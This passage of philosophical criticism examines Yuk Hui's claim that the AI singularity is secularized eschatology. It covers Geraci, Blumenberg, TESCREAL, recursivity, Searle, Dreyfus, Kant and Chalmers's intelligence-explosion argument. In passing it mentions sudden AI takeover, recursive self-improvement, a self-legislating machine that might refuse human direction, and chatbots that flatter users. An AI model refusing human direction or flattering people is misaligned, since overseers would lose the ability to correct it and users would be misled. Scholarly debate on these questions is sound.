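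### What the comparison would have to show

The claim that the singularity is secularized end-times belief could mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that the two ideas have the same structure, that one descends historically from the other, or that both meet the same need.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most careful case that belief in the singularity shares a structure with religious end-times belief. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. He finds the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who resent the slowness and mortality of the body, look forward to a world of computation, and expect to live there after copying their minds into machines.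 The order of events can also match. In some Christian accounts, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the old world, and in Moravec and Kurzweil, technology first makes life on Earth delightful and later supersedes biology.

The claim fits these writers well, but others much less well. Good called his ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", which sounds final, but he did not promise anyone a new body. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone foresees an end (*finis*) without a goal (*telos*). SSRC's *the ai apocalypse* compares fears of superintelligence with the biblical war of Gog and Magog, but in Jewish thought that war leads to redemption, which human extinction would not. Some researchers do not expect a single dramatic event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has distinguished decisive risks from AI, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative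 ones, in which smaller harms slowly weaken a society until it fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh and Geraci, and criticizes such gradual scenarios by examining their mechanisms.

Blumenberg's objection to Löwith is weaker when applied to the singularity. Unlike ordinary progress, the singularity would be a sudden break after which old rules stop applying, so it resembles eschatology more closely than Voltaire's hopes did. But it would still come from within history, because engineers would have to build the machines.

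Structural resemblance to end-times belief is also easy to find, even in Hui's own essay, so it isn't enough to show that an idea is secularized eschatology. Hui compares modern people with the alcoholics described by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who keep taking one more drink until some disaster makes them "hit bottom". The lucky ones survive, change their lives and feel close to God. Hui asks whether humanity can escape that fate, and suggests that intelligent machines offer the chance to turn around and realize human potential. His essay therefore includes a fallen world, an approaching catastrophe and a transformed humanity.

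It is harder to show that the idea of the singularity descends from end-times belief. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic Ai*, says that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds results from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". That is plausible for bestsellers, which are written for readers raised on such stories, but less so for the intelligence explosion. I. J. Good based his argument for it on what machines might do, so the idea has its own source, as Blumenberg said of progress.

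Comparing cultures could help settle the matter. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) collects stories from several traditions in which powerful beings arrive, live among people, and withdraw without threatening humanity's existence. This supports Hui's view that the fear of a machine apocalypse is partly local. Some of the examples fit poorly, though. One is the Dajjal of Islamic tradition, a deceiver whose coming is a sign of the Last Day. Another is the dinosaurs, whose disappearance is meant to show that powerful creatures can come and go without a moral apocalypse, but they disappeared in a mass extinction.

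The strongest evidence that the singularity meets an old religious need concerns death. Kurzweil kept his late father's papers for decades and used them to build a chatbot that answers in his father's words, which resembles a hope of resurrection. But talk of godlike machines also serves purposes that have little to do with religion, since an executive can promise investors a machine of unlimited value without longing for heaven. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) discusses such talk, including the investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI", alongside Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025.

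Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation probably describes Kurzweil better than the other available accounts. Kurzweil used engineering measurements showing that computing gets cheaper to answer an older question about the purpose of the universe. Because that question didn't come from engineering, a reader can reject his answer and still accept the measurements.

### What Hui means by a myth

About halfway through the essay, Hui writes, "So far, the singularity remains a myth". He adds that it is misleading, and harmful when people present it as the near future. He then writes that even if we associate the singularity with eschatology, "it" contributes nothing to the understanding of AI or its future. "It" could refer to the singularity or to the theological comparison. In either case, Löwith's work doesn't explain what a learning machine can do.

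This fits poorly with his 2019 essay, whose criticism relied heavily on calling the singularity and the intelligence explosion apocalyptic. The two essays are consistent if the earlier one is about how people imagine history and the later one adds that people can't learn anything about machines from this. His closing demand that people stop repeating the apocalyptic view supports this reading. But the reading weakens his critique, because calling an intelligence explosion apocalyptic is then no objection to an argument that one will happen.

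His use of Blumenberg raises the same difficulty. Blumenberg objected to scholars who explained the modern age away as disguised Christianity and so missed what was new in it. Hui writes that "likewise" the eschatological imaginary, together with industrial propaganda and stereotypes about machines, hides what is new in AI. He is thinking of enthusiasts and doomsayers. But an exact parallel would direct Blumenberg's objection at critics who explain forecasts about AI away as disguised Christianity, and Hui had come close to doing that himself.

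In their introduction to the issue, the e-flux editors interpreted Hui more gently, describing eschatology in his essay as "merely a device for contemplating ultimate outcomes". Good and Vinge were contemplating ultimate outcomes, so on this reading eschatology would not be a fault in their work. But this reading is hard to reconcile with Hui's wish to free reason from its path toward an apocalyptic end.

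Although Hui calls the singularity a myth, he also leaves open the possibility that it could happen. He says that machines can move toward it only by dealing with content as well as form, which he thought ChatGPT could not yet do. This is consistent with his refusal in 2017 to rule out superintelligence. His claim that the singularity is not near is a forecast, and by his own account theology cannot support it. The forecast therefore depends entirely on his view of what the machines of 2023 lacked, and machines have improved a great deal since then.

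### Whether origins count against a forecast

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the Big Bang theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, but Lemaître was right, and in the 1960s radio astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe.

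Hui does not commit the fallacy outright, because he accepts that an apocalyptic picture can accompany a real danger. He lists climate collapse alongside robot revolt as evoking the end times, but then says that fighting climate change should be our top priority. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* notes that opponents of climate action call scientists fanatics and that conservatives describe "woke" politics as a religion. People can make this charge against almost any cause that others care about. The article still finds striking resonances between ancient Christian debates and talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

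Religious writers can also keep the two questions apart. *The Singularity Has Already Happened*, a 2025 essay in the religious magazine First Things, discusses Kurzweil's eschatology but grants that his predictions seem less speculative now that language models have passed the Turing test. Geraci, who has done more than anyone to document the apocalyptic pattern, treats human-level AI as an open possibility. His *Religion among Robots* considers how the study of religion might help people accept intelligent machines into their communities if such machines ever appear.

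There is a better argument from religious form, which concerns the forecasters instead of the forecast. If people are inclined to believe that they live just before the great event, whatever the evidence, then their saying so tells us less. Bayes's rule shows how much less:

odds after hearing them = odds before × P(they predict it, if it is near) / P(they predict it, if it is not near)

If you think there is a 20 percent chance that the singularity is near, your odds are 1 to 4. A reliable group of experts would predict it 80 percent of the time if it were near and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so their prediction would multiply your odds by four and raise the chance to 50 percent. But if a longing for the end makes them predict it 60 percent of the time even when it is not near, their prediction would raise your odds by only a third, and the chance to 25 percent.

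A bias of this sort can make the experts' opinion much weaker evidence. That would lower the estimate toward the 20 percent you would have believed without them, but not below it, unless they are more likely to predict the singularity when it is not coming than when it is.

It also matters less when forecasters give reasons that other people can check. A reader can check a proof without knowing the mathematician's religion. With arguments about an intelligence explosion, readers can check some of the reasoning but have to trust the forecaster for the rest, because the arguments involve guesses, such as how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. A hopeful or frightened person could bias such a guess without noticing.

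Whether such people do so is a factual question. One sign would be that forecasters keep postponing their dates. The first Christians expected the end within their lifetimes, and when it did not come, theologians came to teach that the decisive event had already happened. The record for the singularity is mixed. Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century was wrong, while Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for a quarter of a century. Another test would compare forecasters from different religious backgrounds who have seen the same evidence. If Buddhist and Christian forecasters gave the same dates, belief in the Last Judgement would probably not be the cause.

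Bias can also lead people to dismiss talk of the end of the world. Someone who associates it with cranks on street corners has a motive to reject it, because they want to seem sensible, as many academics do.

### A different ancestry

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to another source, twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Their acronym joins seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writings), effective altruism (trying to do as much good as possible with one's money and career) and longtermism (giving great weight to people who will live in the distant future). They argue that these movements share ideals inherited from eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes survive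 in the effort to build general AI. In their view, this effort harms marginalized groups and concentrates power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its promoters evade accountability.

The link to eugenics has a historical basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. The argument is mostly about values, and an idea's origins can matter more for values than for forecasts. If a movement still ranks people by intelligence, it is fair to ask where that practice came from.

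People who take the risks of AI seriously have objected mainly that the acronym TESCREAL groups together schools of thought that disagree, as Ozy Brennan complained in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Some of the people it covers want to build superintelligence as soon as possible, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it. Also, not everyone who worries about AI belongs to one of the seven schools. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names through technical research that helped to create modern neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

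This argument also risks the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics to study heredity, and both were committed eugenicists. Epidemiologists still use correlation coefficients, including to measure racism's effects on health. A defender of Gebru and Torres could answer that statisticians had to discard a good deal of what Galton believed, and that AI companies have not yet done the same.

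Geraci traces the singularity to Jewish and Christian ideas of apocalypse, Gebru and Torres to eugenics, and Hui to the European idea of world history. All of them could be partly right, since ideas have many sources. But such different accounts of much the same belief also suggest that critics can easily find the source they are looking for.

Blumenberg gives a reason to worry about these movements whether or not they descend from religious belief in the end times. He thought endless progress was safer than progress toward a final goal, because people who believe they know the goal of history can feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it. An investor who is sure that AI will produce a paradise for trillions may not care much what happens to the workers who check its answers. This objection is serious, and it is stronger if the technology works.

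Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, and not attempt general intelligence. Many of those who fear superintelligence would gladly accept this. The two camps distrust each other's motives but support rather similar limits on what companies should build. They still disagree about whether a general system is a real prospect or a fantasy. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the singularity lies on the path of actual AI research, a question that tracing the idea's intellectual origins cannot answer.

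### Machines as prostheses

The first of Hui's three closing proposals is to suspend the stereotype of machines as imitation humans, "instead of suspending the development of AI". He was writing three months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He wants to replace the stereotype with what he calls a culture of prosthesis. A prosthesis extends what a person can do, as a telescope extends sight, and Hui argues that access to truth has always depended on such tools. He suggests a dialogue with the economist Amartya Sen, who judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and to be. By that standard, a chatbot should help a student find the hole in her own argument rather than write her essay for her, even if the resulting essays would be equally good.

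The second proposal is to understand machines without mystifying them or ourselves, and to fit them into many different ways of living and thinking. *ChatGPT and the Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zashikhina, 2025) connects Hui's ideas about ChatGPT with technological homogenization. For example, if students in Cairo, Lima and Seoul all ask the same chatbot to explain their own history, they may start to tell it in the same way.

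The third is to stop repeating the apocalyptic view of history, so that people can experiment with ethical ways of living with machines. Hui thinks transhumanists and cultural pessimists share this view, since both expect an apocalypse and disagree only about whether to welcome it. He is probably right that a person who expects either heaven or extinction in five years will take little interest in how schools use chatbots. Blumenberg said something similar of the first Christians, who had no reason to care about a world they expected to end soon. But their indifference was a mistake only because the world did not end as they expected.

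The proposals also depend on people remaining the users of the machines. A prosthesis needs a wearer who decides where to go. Good's machine, which designs its own successors, might not need a user, and Simondon had already described people losing their central place in production to much simpler devices. A culture of prosthesis could be a reason not to build Good's machine, but Hui doesn't explain how it would restrain such a machine if somebody else had built it.

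Hui ends by calling it "highly probable" that the industry's prophets will soon realize that machines can predict the future better than they can. Vinge made nearly the same point in 1993 and took it as a reason to believe in the singularity.

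## Hui's account of how learning machines work, and the objections to it

Hui's claim in 2023 that the singularity was not near depended on his view of what ChatGPT could do. He had worked out much of that view in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), and he took it further in *Kant Machine* (2026), a short book about how Kant's philosophy can help us understand AI. Hui thinks most other philosophical critics of AI underestimate the machines. He argues that they still imagine a computer as a sort of clock, and so they attack the wrong thing.

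### Clocks, spiders and thermostats

A clock works by what Hui calls linear causality. Each gear turns the next, and if one is missing the clock stops. Living things cope better with damage. Hui's example is a spider that loses two legs, finds its balance again and walks on. The example appears in *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of an interview he gave Filosofie Magazine in July 2026.

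Kant tried to explain the difference between machines and organisms in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). One wheel of a watch moves another but does not make it, whereas a tree grows leaves that in turn keep the tree alive. Kant thought mechanical laws could not fully explain how organisms do this, so people have to judge an organism as if it had a purpose. He called this reflective judgment, in which a person has only a particular case and must look for a rule. Someone who finds a painting beautiful judges in this way, since no rule determines which paintings are beautiful. In determinative judgment, a person already has a rule and applies it, as a customs officer applies a list of banned goods.

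Hui sees reflective judgment as an early version of feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener made the central idea of cybernetics in 1948. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. The effect of each action becomes a cause of the next. Wiener thought such machines had ended the quarrel between mechanists and vitalists, who believed that life needs something beyond mechanism. He consigned the whole controversy to "the limbo of badly posed questions", a phrase Hui quoted to the media theorist Geert Lovink in *On Recursivity and Contingency* (2019).

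Hui largely accepts this. He told Romero Contreras that it would be absurd to call a machine a living being. But machines now use a kind of causality that people once found only in living things, so he thinks philosophers can't dismiss ChatGPT as if it were a seventeenth-century device.

Hui acknowledges that linear and recursive machines did not arrive in separate eras. James Watt's steam engines already had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that partly closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. A machine, including a chatbot, can be linear in one part and recursive in another.

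### Recursivity and contingency

Recursivity is Hui's term for a process that returns to itself to determine itself while taking in unforeseen events. He told Lovink that the idea had fascinated him since he studied computer science, where he learned about functions that call themselves, such as

f(x) = f(x − 1) + a

If f(0) is 0, then f(3) is f(2) + a, f(2) is f(1) + a, and so on down to f(0), so f(3) is 3a. A few lines of code can carry out many steps this way. Hui compares this process to a spiral because the function keeps returning to the same definition, each time with a different input.

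Contingency, the other half of the title, means what might have happened otherwise. An unexpected event can wreck a clock, but Hui says a recursive system can absorb it and develop. He points out that machine learning tolerates a lot of noise and sometimes works better with it. With image generators, for example, engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture.

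However, the function Hui chose takes in nothing unforeseen and always returns 3a. A loop that adds up three copies of a gives the same answer, and programmers can rewrite any recursive program as a loop. The openness to events that Hui values must therefore come from something other than a function calling itself.

In the book, Hui applies the idea well beyond programming. *Yuk Hui's Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown* (Erkan, 2020) describes how he traces it from Kant through Friedrich Schelling, who saw nature as a self-organizing system, and Hegel, to the later cyberneticians, who studied how a system and its environment shape each other. Erkan quotes Hui's description of the goal of such a system as "a constant self-regulatory process" instead of a fixed point. A thermostat, for example, keeps regulating the temperature after the room reaches its setting. If technology as a whole worked this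 way, there would be no reason to expect it to end in one final event.

Hui told Lovink that people still treat organic thinking as a remedy for industrialism, while engineers are building it into systems of control. He calls earlier tools "organized inorganic" matter, because people shaped them for their own use. Large technical systems are "organizing inorganic", because they arrange the lives of the people who use them. A person who clicks on a video changes what the site shows her next, which changes what she clicks on after that. A critic who attacks the site as a cold mechanism misses how it holds the viewer's attention. This is the most useful part of Hui's account, and it would be just as useful if machines never became more intelligent.

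### Searle's room and Dreyfus's chess players

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, receiving questions written in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but instructions in English tell him which symbols to send back. People outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise follow a program without understanding anything.

In the 2023 e-flux essay, Hui claims that Searle's argument applies only to a computer that works like an eighteenth-century automaton. He mentions the Digesting Duck, a mechanical bird that appeared to eat and excrete, and the Mechanical Turk, which played chess. The Turk is an odd example of mechanism, because it had a human player hidden inside. Hui thinks Searle ignored the recursive way in which today's machines calculate.

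This reply fails for a reason Hui himself gives. He notes that Kurt Gödel's recursive functions, Alan Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus are equivalent, so whatever one can compute, the others can too. A person with a pencil and enough time could therefore do all of ChatGPT's arithmetic by hand and produce a sentence in Chinese without knowing what it meant. Searle gave roughly this answer to defenders of neural networks in 1990. His argument isn't out of date, though it may fail for other reasons, since many philosophers think the understanding would belong to the whole system and not to the person.

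It also sets no limit on performance, because the answers that come out of Searle's room are perfect.

Hui has a better point when he draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who thinks a machine's symbols could have meaning in a different way from human language. On this view, it is a mistake to judge ChatGPT by whether it understands a word exactly as a person does. Hui also accepts the linguist Noam Chomsky's description of ChatGPT as a statistical engine for matching patterns, but says ChatGPT does more than that.

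Dreyfus, whose critique of AI once convinced Hui, argued instead that human expertise depends mainly on informal, unconscious processes rather than on manipulating symbols, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. A strong chess player sees danger before she could state any rule for finding it. The New Statesman (2023) credits Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) with showing that AI researchers of the time misunderstood what intelligence is.

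One of those researchers was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hui (2021), in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the debate between Minsky and Dreyfus as one between mechanism and organism, in order to show where Dreyfus's critique stops. If Dreyfus's case rests on contrasting a living mind with a rule-following machine, it weakens once machines learn. Events have supported Hui here. Programs such as AlphaGo judge positions without written rules, which is close to what Dreyfus had thought beyond computers. (Dreyfus later granted that neural networks escaped some of his objections, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do.)

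Hui begins the paper by asking how anyone can state the limit of a technology that "virtually has no limit". He draws on Minsky, who said that researchers had never agreed on a theory of intelligence and that AI offers only one model of it. The limit would then lie in that model. Other traditions have understood intelligence differently, and Hui hopes that diversity of thought ("noodiversity") could lead to diverse technologies.

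Hui's example is Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher who spent much of his career in Hong Kong. Kant held that human beings know things only as they appear to the senses. He thought only God could have intellectual intuition, the ability to know things as they are in themselves. Mou disagreed, arguing that Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists had all shown how people could cultivate it.

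If Mou was right, there is a kind of insight that a machine cannot gain from training on more text. Hui does not seem to be belittling machines, since Mentor (2025), in *Objeto alien, extração infinita, ou das inteligências artificiais*, takes Hui to be saying in the paper that AI might free itself from inherited ideas of intelligence. But the intuition Mou describes is a form of moral and spiritual understanding. It would not by itself teach a sage how to design a faster chip, and an engineer might know how without having it.

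### Rules, habits and a man who forgot nothing

*Kant Machine* sorts AI by the philosophers it resembles. A Cartesian machine, like Descartes, reasons from principles it already has. The symbolic AI of the 1950s and after worked this way, using explicit rules that programmers wrote. A Humean machine learns by association, as David Hume thought people do when they expect the sun to rise because it always has. A Cartesian spam filter might block every message containing the word "lottery", while a Humean one counts the words that appear in messages people have marked as spam. Cartesian machines fail on cases their rules don't cover, and Humean machines fail on cases unlike anything in their data.

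Kant thought each philosopher was partly right. The senses show us a ball striking a window and then the glass breaking, but to experience this as cause and effect we must already have the idea of a cause. 421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the book, quotes Hui's conclusion that intelligence "is neither rational nor empirical; it is transcendental". He means that intelligence depends on structures that make experience possible.

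In *The Thinking Machine* (2026), a response to the book, the cultural theorist Alex Taek-Gwang Lee thinks the contrast between Descartes and Hume is too neat. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a network of simplified neurons that either fire or don't. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs signals from both to fire, and "or" if it needs only one. The first neural network was therefore also a logical machine. Lee adds that engineers fix much of a modern language model before it sees any data, including its architecture, how it divides text into pieces and how it measures error. This seems close to Kant's view, and suggests that the combination of structure and experience Hui prefers already describes ordinary AI.

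Hui also objects to the assumption that more data alone will produce a machine that knows more. In the July 2026 interview, he illustrates this with "Funes the Memorious", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man who remembers everything. Funes is annoyed that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. Because he can't ignore details, he can't form general ideas.

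Engineers call this failure overfitting. A flexible enough curve can pass exactly through ten measurements and still be badly wrong between them. Fitting the same curve to a thousand measurements usually helps, because it can no longer pass through every point and has to follow the trend. Funes's problem is that he has unlimited room to store what he sees. A language model has much less room than it would need to store its training text, so it has to find regularities. Hui is right that data alone guarantees nothing, since a million copies of one page teach a model very little, but Funes is a poor argument against training on more data.

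Hui had given Romero Contreras a better example. After the 2008 financial crisis, Alan Greenspan, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, explained that the industry's models had used only about twenty years of data. Hui replied that with a hundred years of data, we would end up lamenting that we had only a hundred years, and incomplete ones at that. Records of the past can't include events that have never happened. But people have the same limitation, and many experienced bankers who used no models also missed the crisis.

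### What returns to what

Hui calls recursivity the "soul" of generative AI. Lee objects that the word covers operations that have little in common except that something returns or depends on an earlier state. The five operations he has in mind differ considerably in what returns and where it goes.

| Process | What returns | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive function | The value for a smaller number | Into the same definition, to give the next value |
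| Recurrent network | The network's previous state | Into the network, along with the new input |
| Feedback controller | A measurement of what the last action did to the world | Into a comparison with a target that somebody set |
| Gradient descent (the usual way to train a network) | The slope of the error | Into the network's parameters, which change |
| Token-by-token generation | The piece of text just produced | Into the text the model reads next |

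In the simplest recurrent network, a single unit might keep half its previous value and add any new input. If it receives an input of 1 and then nothing, its value goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The unit behaves as though it remembers because the past affects its present value, but nothing in it represents the past as past. Lee says McCulloch and Pitts were careful about this distinction, and he thinks Hui should have been too: "Formal equivalence is not causal identity."

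Gradient descent does make a lasting change. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and engineers measure its error as (w − 3)². At each step the training program moves w against the slope of the error, by a tenth of that slope:

new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 3)

Starting from 0, w goes to 0.6, then 1.08, then 1.464, and keeps getting closer to 3. No step in the procedure can check whether 3 is the right target.

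When a chatbot answers a question, its parameters usually stay the same. Given "The capital of France is", it produces "Paris", adds that to the text and runs again on the longer text. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction affects the rest of the conversation, but it changes the parameters only if the company later uses it for training. Lee insists that an institution decides whether to do this, and that people who confuse running a model with training it make AI look as if it were continually transforming itself. They also overlook the datasets, workers and political aims behind it.

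Part of ChatGPT's operation is linear. While it computes one token, information passes through the network's layers in order, much as motion passes through the gears of Hui's clock, and no later layer affects an earlier one. The loop arises because each new token is added to the text the network uses to compute the next one. Hui's claim that learning machines improve by interpreting unexpected events is therefore true of training but only loosely true of a chatbot in use.

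Hui could answer that he always meant recursivity as a general name, and a general name can be useful. Apart from the recursive function, which takes no new input, all these processes have the form

next state = F(present state, new input)

Mathematicians who study this form can explain behavior that several kinds of feedback loop share. In the example above, each step multiplies the difference between w and 3 by 0.8. If the engineers made the steps eleven times larger, each step would multiply the difference by −1.2, and w would jump back and forth across 3, landing further away each time. A heating system that reacts too strongly and too late can swing between too hot and too cold for much the same reason. But the general form does not show which loops learn and which merely repeat, let alone which reflect. Hui needs those distinctions to get from feedback to reflective judgment, so Lee's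 objection stands.

Companies are also joining these loops. A system can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and its makers can train the next version on the attempts that succeeded. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, would join them further. Lee's question would still be worth asking about each link.

### The Kant test

The second part of *Kant Machine* is about morality. Some researchers have proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which judges compare a machine's moral conversation with a person's. Hui thinks this test rewards imitation. In a passage quoted in David Roome's book review, Hui instead proposes a Kantian Moral Test, based on the question "is a machine capable of being moral?"

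For Kant, a moral person is autonomous: she gives herself the law through her own reason. Someone who follows a rule only because it came from outside is heteronomous, even if the rule is good. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. He does the right thing, but Kant sees no moral worth in it. A chatbot that gives honest answers because its makers rewarded honest answers in training looks a lot like the shopkeeper. Hui concludes that a machine by definition cannot be autonomous, because it always follows rules that someone else imposed.

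The Kant test works better as a definition of what being moral would require than as a test, since no judge could carry it out. Kant thought experience could never prove that anyone had acted purely from duty, so people could not reliably pass it either.

Lee agrees that machines lack autonomy, but thinks Hui moves too quickly from complexity toward autonomy. Kant had compared a mind whose thoughts all follow from earlier causes to a turnspit, a clockwork device for turning roasting meat. Once wound, it moves by itself, but it only unfolds what somebody put into it. More complicated clockwork would not make it autonomous. This also weakens Hui's claim to Romero Contreras in 2025 that machines' ability to use noise suggests another way to resolve Kant's opposition between determinism and freedom, because something can be unpredictable, like a die, without governing itself.

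Lee applies the same reasoning to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. Borrowing money with a false promise fails this test, because nobody would believe promises if everyone made false ones. A program could run the test, but it would be following a procedure its programmers chose.

People also get their first principles from others, mostly from their parents. Kant would reply that an adult can examine those principles and reject them. Whether a machine could do the same depends partly on what freedom is. Kant thought freedom required independence from natural causes, but many philosophers disagree with him and would not accept that the question can be settled by definition.

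### Alignment as the wrong question

In the 2026 interview, Hui calls alignment the wrong question. Norms differ between cultures and within a single country, and a machine that follows them still does not judge. He says people cannot hand over judgment to a weapons system that selects targets or to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear.

Hui is right that alignment cannot replace moral judgment. Even if an army had a drone that perfectly followed its orders, someone would still have to decide whether the orders were right. But most alignment researchers want a system that does what people intend and doesn't deceive them. In Kant's terms, that system would be reliably heteronomous, not a moral agent. A machine that gave itself its own laws might refuse to follow ours. The need for human judgment does not make it a mistake to ask whether a system will do what people intend.

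Lee agrees that nobody can neutrally encode shared values, but draws a more practical conclusion than Hui. He treats alignment as a political matter of who sets a system's objectives, by what procedure, and who answers for the results. He warns that appeals to national or cultural values can hide disagreement within a society, a danger for any project that assigns technologies to cultures. He also dislikes comparing machines to slaves, because he thinks machines lack the autonomy that masters suppress in slaves.

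Roome, who writes from practical theology, admires the book and thinks people who work on alignment need to hear its argument. But he objects that Hui places moral reasoning almost entirely inside one rational mind, when people acquire judgment slowly, in the company of others and under the pressure of real situations. He worries more about tired people letting a fluent system do their moral thinking than about a machine becoming conscious. For example, a hospital chaplain who always asks a chatbot what to say to a grieving family may never learn to sit with them, even if nothing the chaplain says is wrong.

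Elsewhere, Hui supplies some of what Roome finds missing, though mostly as advice for individual users. He told Romero Contreras that technologies are artificial organs, and distinguished those that help people develop from those that damage their attention or make them addicted. He is happy to have ChatGPT edit a paragraph but would not ask it to write an essay, because he writes from intuition, experience, mood and political concern as well as from information.

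In the last part of the book, Hui argues that an algorithm could not produce the lasting peace that Kant described in 1795. He rejects the fantasy of a planetary superintelligence that calculates peace from above, and describes peace as a recursive process in which countries keep revising their arrangements through conflict, law and trade. Lee finds this more persuasive than the chapters on machines, but points out that Hui is by now using "algorithm" as a figure of speech. Hui does not specify a set of possible states, a rule for moving between them or a way to tell when the process has succeeded.

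### Autonomy and ability

None of this shows that a machine without autonomy would be less capable. Kant's shopkeeper gives correct change even though he does it out of self-interest. A chemist who doesn't care why her employer assigned her a problem can still discover a drug that works.

Morality is a special case because, on Kant's view, an act's moral worth depends on its motive, so an imitation of a moral act may have none. An imitation of a proof, however, is still a proof if every step is valid. Lee says a machine may simulate reflection without adopting the principles by which it reflects, but such a machine could still make one discovery after another.

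Hui does not seem to claim otherwise. In 2021 he wrote that AI has virtually no limit. In 2023 he called machine reflection "purely formal", but he did not say it would stay that way. He also questioned how long Smith's distinction between reckoning, which machines can do, and judgment, which they can't, would hold. In 2026 he said machines would not get flesh and blood, and that these would be "more of a limitation for them than an added value". Dreyfus had thought nearly the opposite, that machines fell short partly because they had no bodies.

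Hui comes closest to naming a limit on AI's ability in his remark to Romero Contreras that AI solves at most concrete problems, especially those that people can reduce to calculation. Those problems may be a very large class. A program could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one proves a given theorem. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, though probably not in any practical amount of time. So finding proofs is reducible to calculation in principle, and the practical question is how much faster a machine can find them.

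Hui might have made a stronger argument from reflective judgment. Scientists often have to find a rule when nobody has given them one, and a machine that could not do this would be a poor researcher. But in his own history, Hui presents recursive machines as already having a basic form of reflection, so he can't easily say that they lack it altogether. He would need to identify a kind of discovery that depends on choosing one's own laws. Choosing which questions are worth asking is a plausible candidate, but a person could choose the question and have a machine answer it, and whether machines can learn to choose good questions would have to be tested.

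If Hui is right about autonomy, alignment matters more as machines become more capable. A system that can pursue a goal very well but cannot judge whether the goal is good relies entirely on people to choose a good goal and specify it accurately.

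## The intelligence explosion argument, tested against the critique premise by premise

To set off an intelligence explosion, a machine would only need skill at designing machines, not autonomy in Kant's sense. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design machines better than people can, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that opponents could see which step they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a superintelligence, which would exceed the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are, in substance:

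1. Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
2. Extension: once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban.

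The intelligence explosion argument assumes that we can rank people and machines by intelligence, which Hui has questioned. It does not depend on Providence or the decline of the West.

### One scale of intelligence

Hui argued in 2021 that AI offers one model of intelligence among several, and he contrasted it with the insight that Mou Zongsan found in Chinese thought. If intelligence is many things, "more intelligent than any human" may have no clear meaning. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies made a similar complaint after hearing Chalmers present the argument, saying that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but only by how their intelligence compares with people's, so it remains unclear what "more intelligent" means.

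Chalmers saw the problem and rebuilt the argument without the concept of intelligence. The new version uses two capacities, G and H. A system with more G must be proportionately better at making systems that have G, and programming ability is a plausible example of G. H must be a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, both G and H will explode unless something prevents it.

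Hui's objection bears on H. If Mou was right about moral insight, successive machines that are each better at programming need not become any wiser, and Chalmers suspects that wisdom might not keep pace. An intelligence explosion could then be narrower than its name suggests. But H could also be the ability to do chemistry or design weapons. An explosion in those abilities would matter just as much if the machines lacked wisdom, and would be more alarming.

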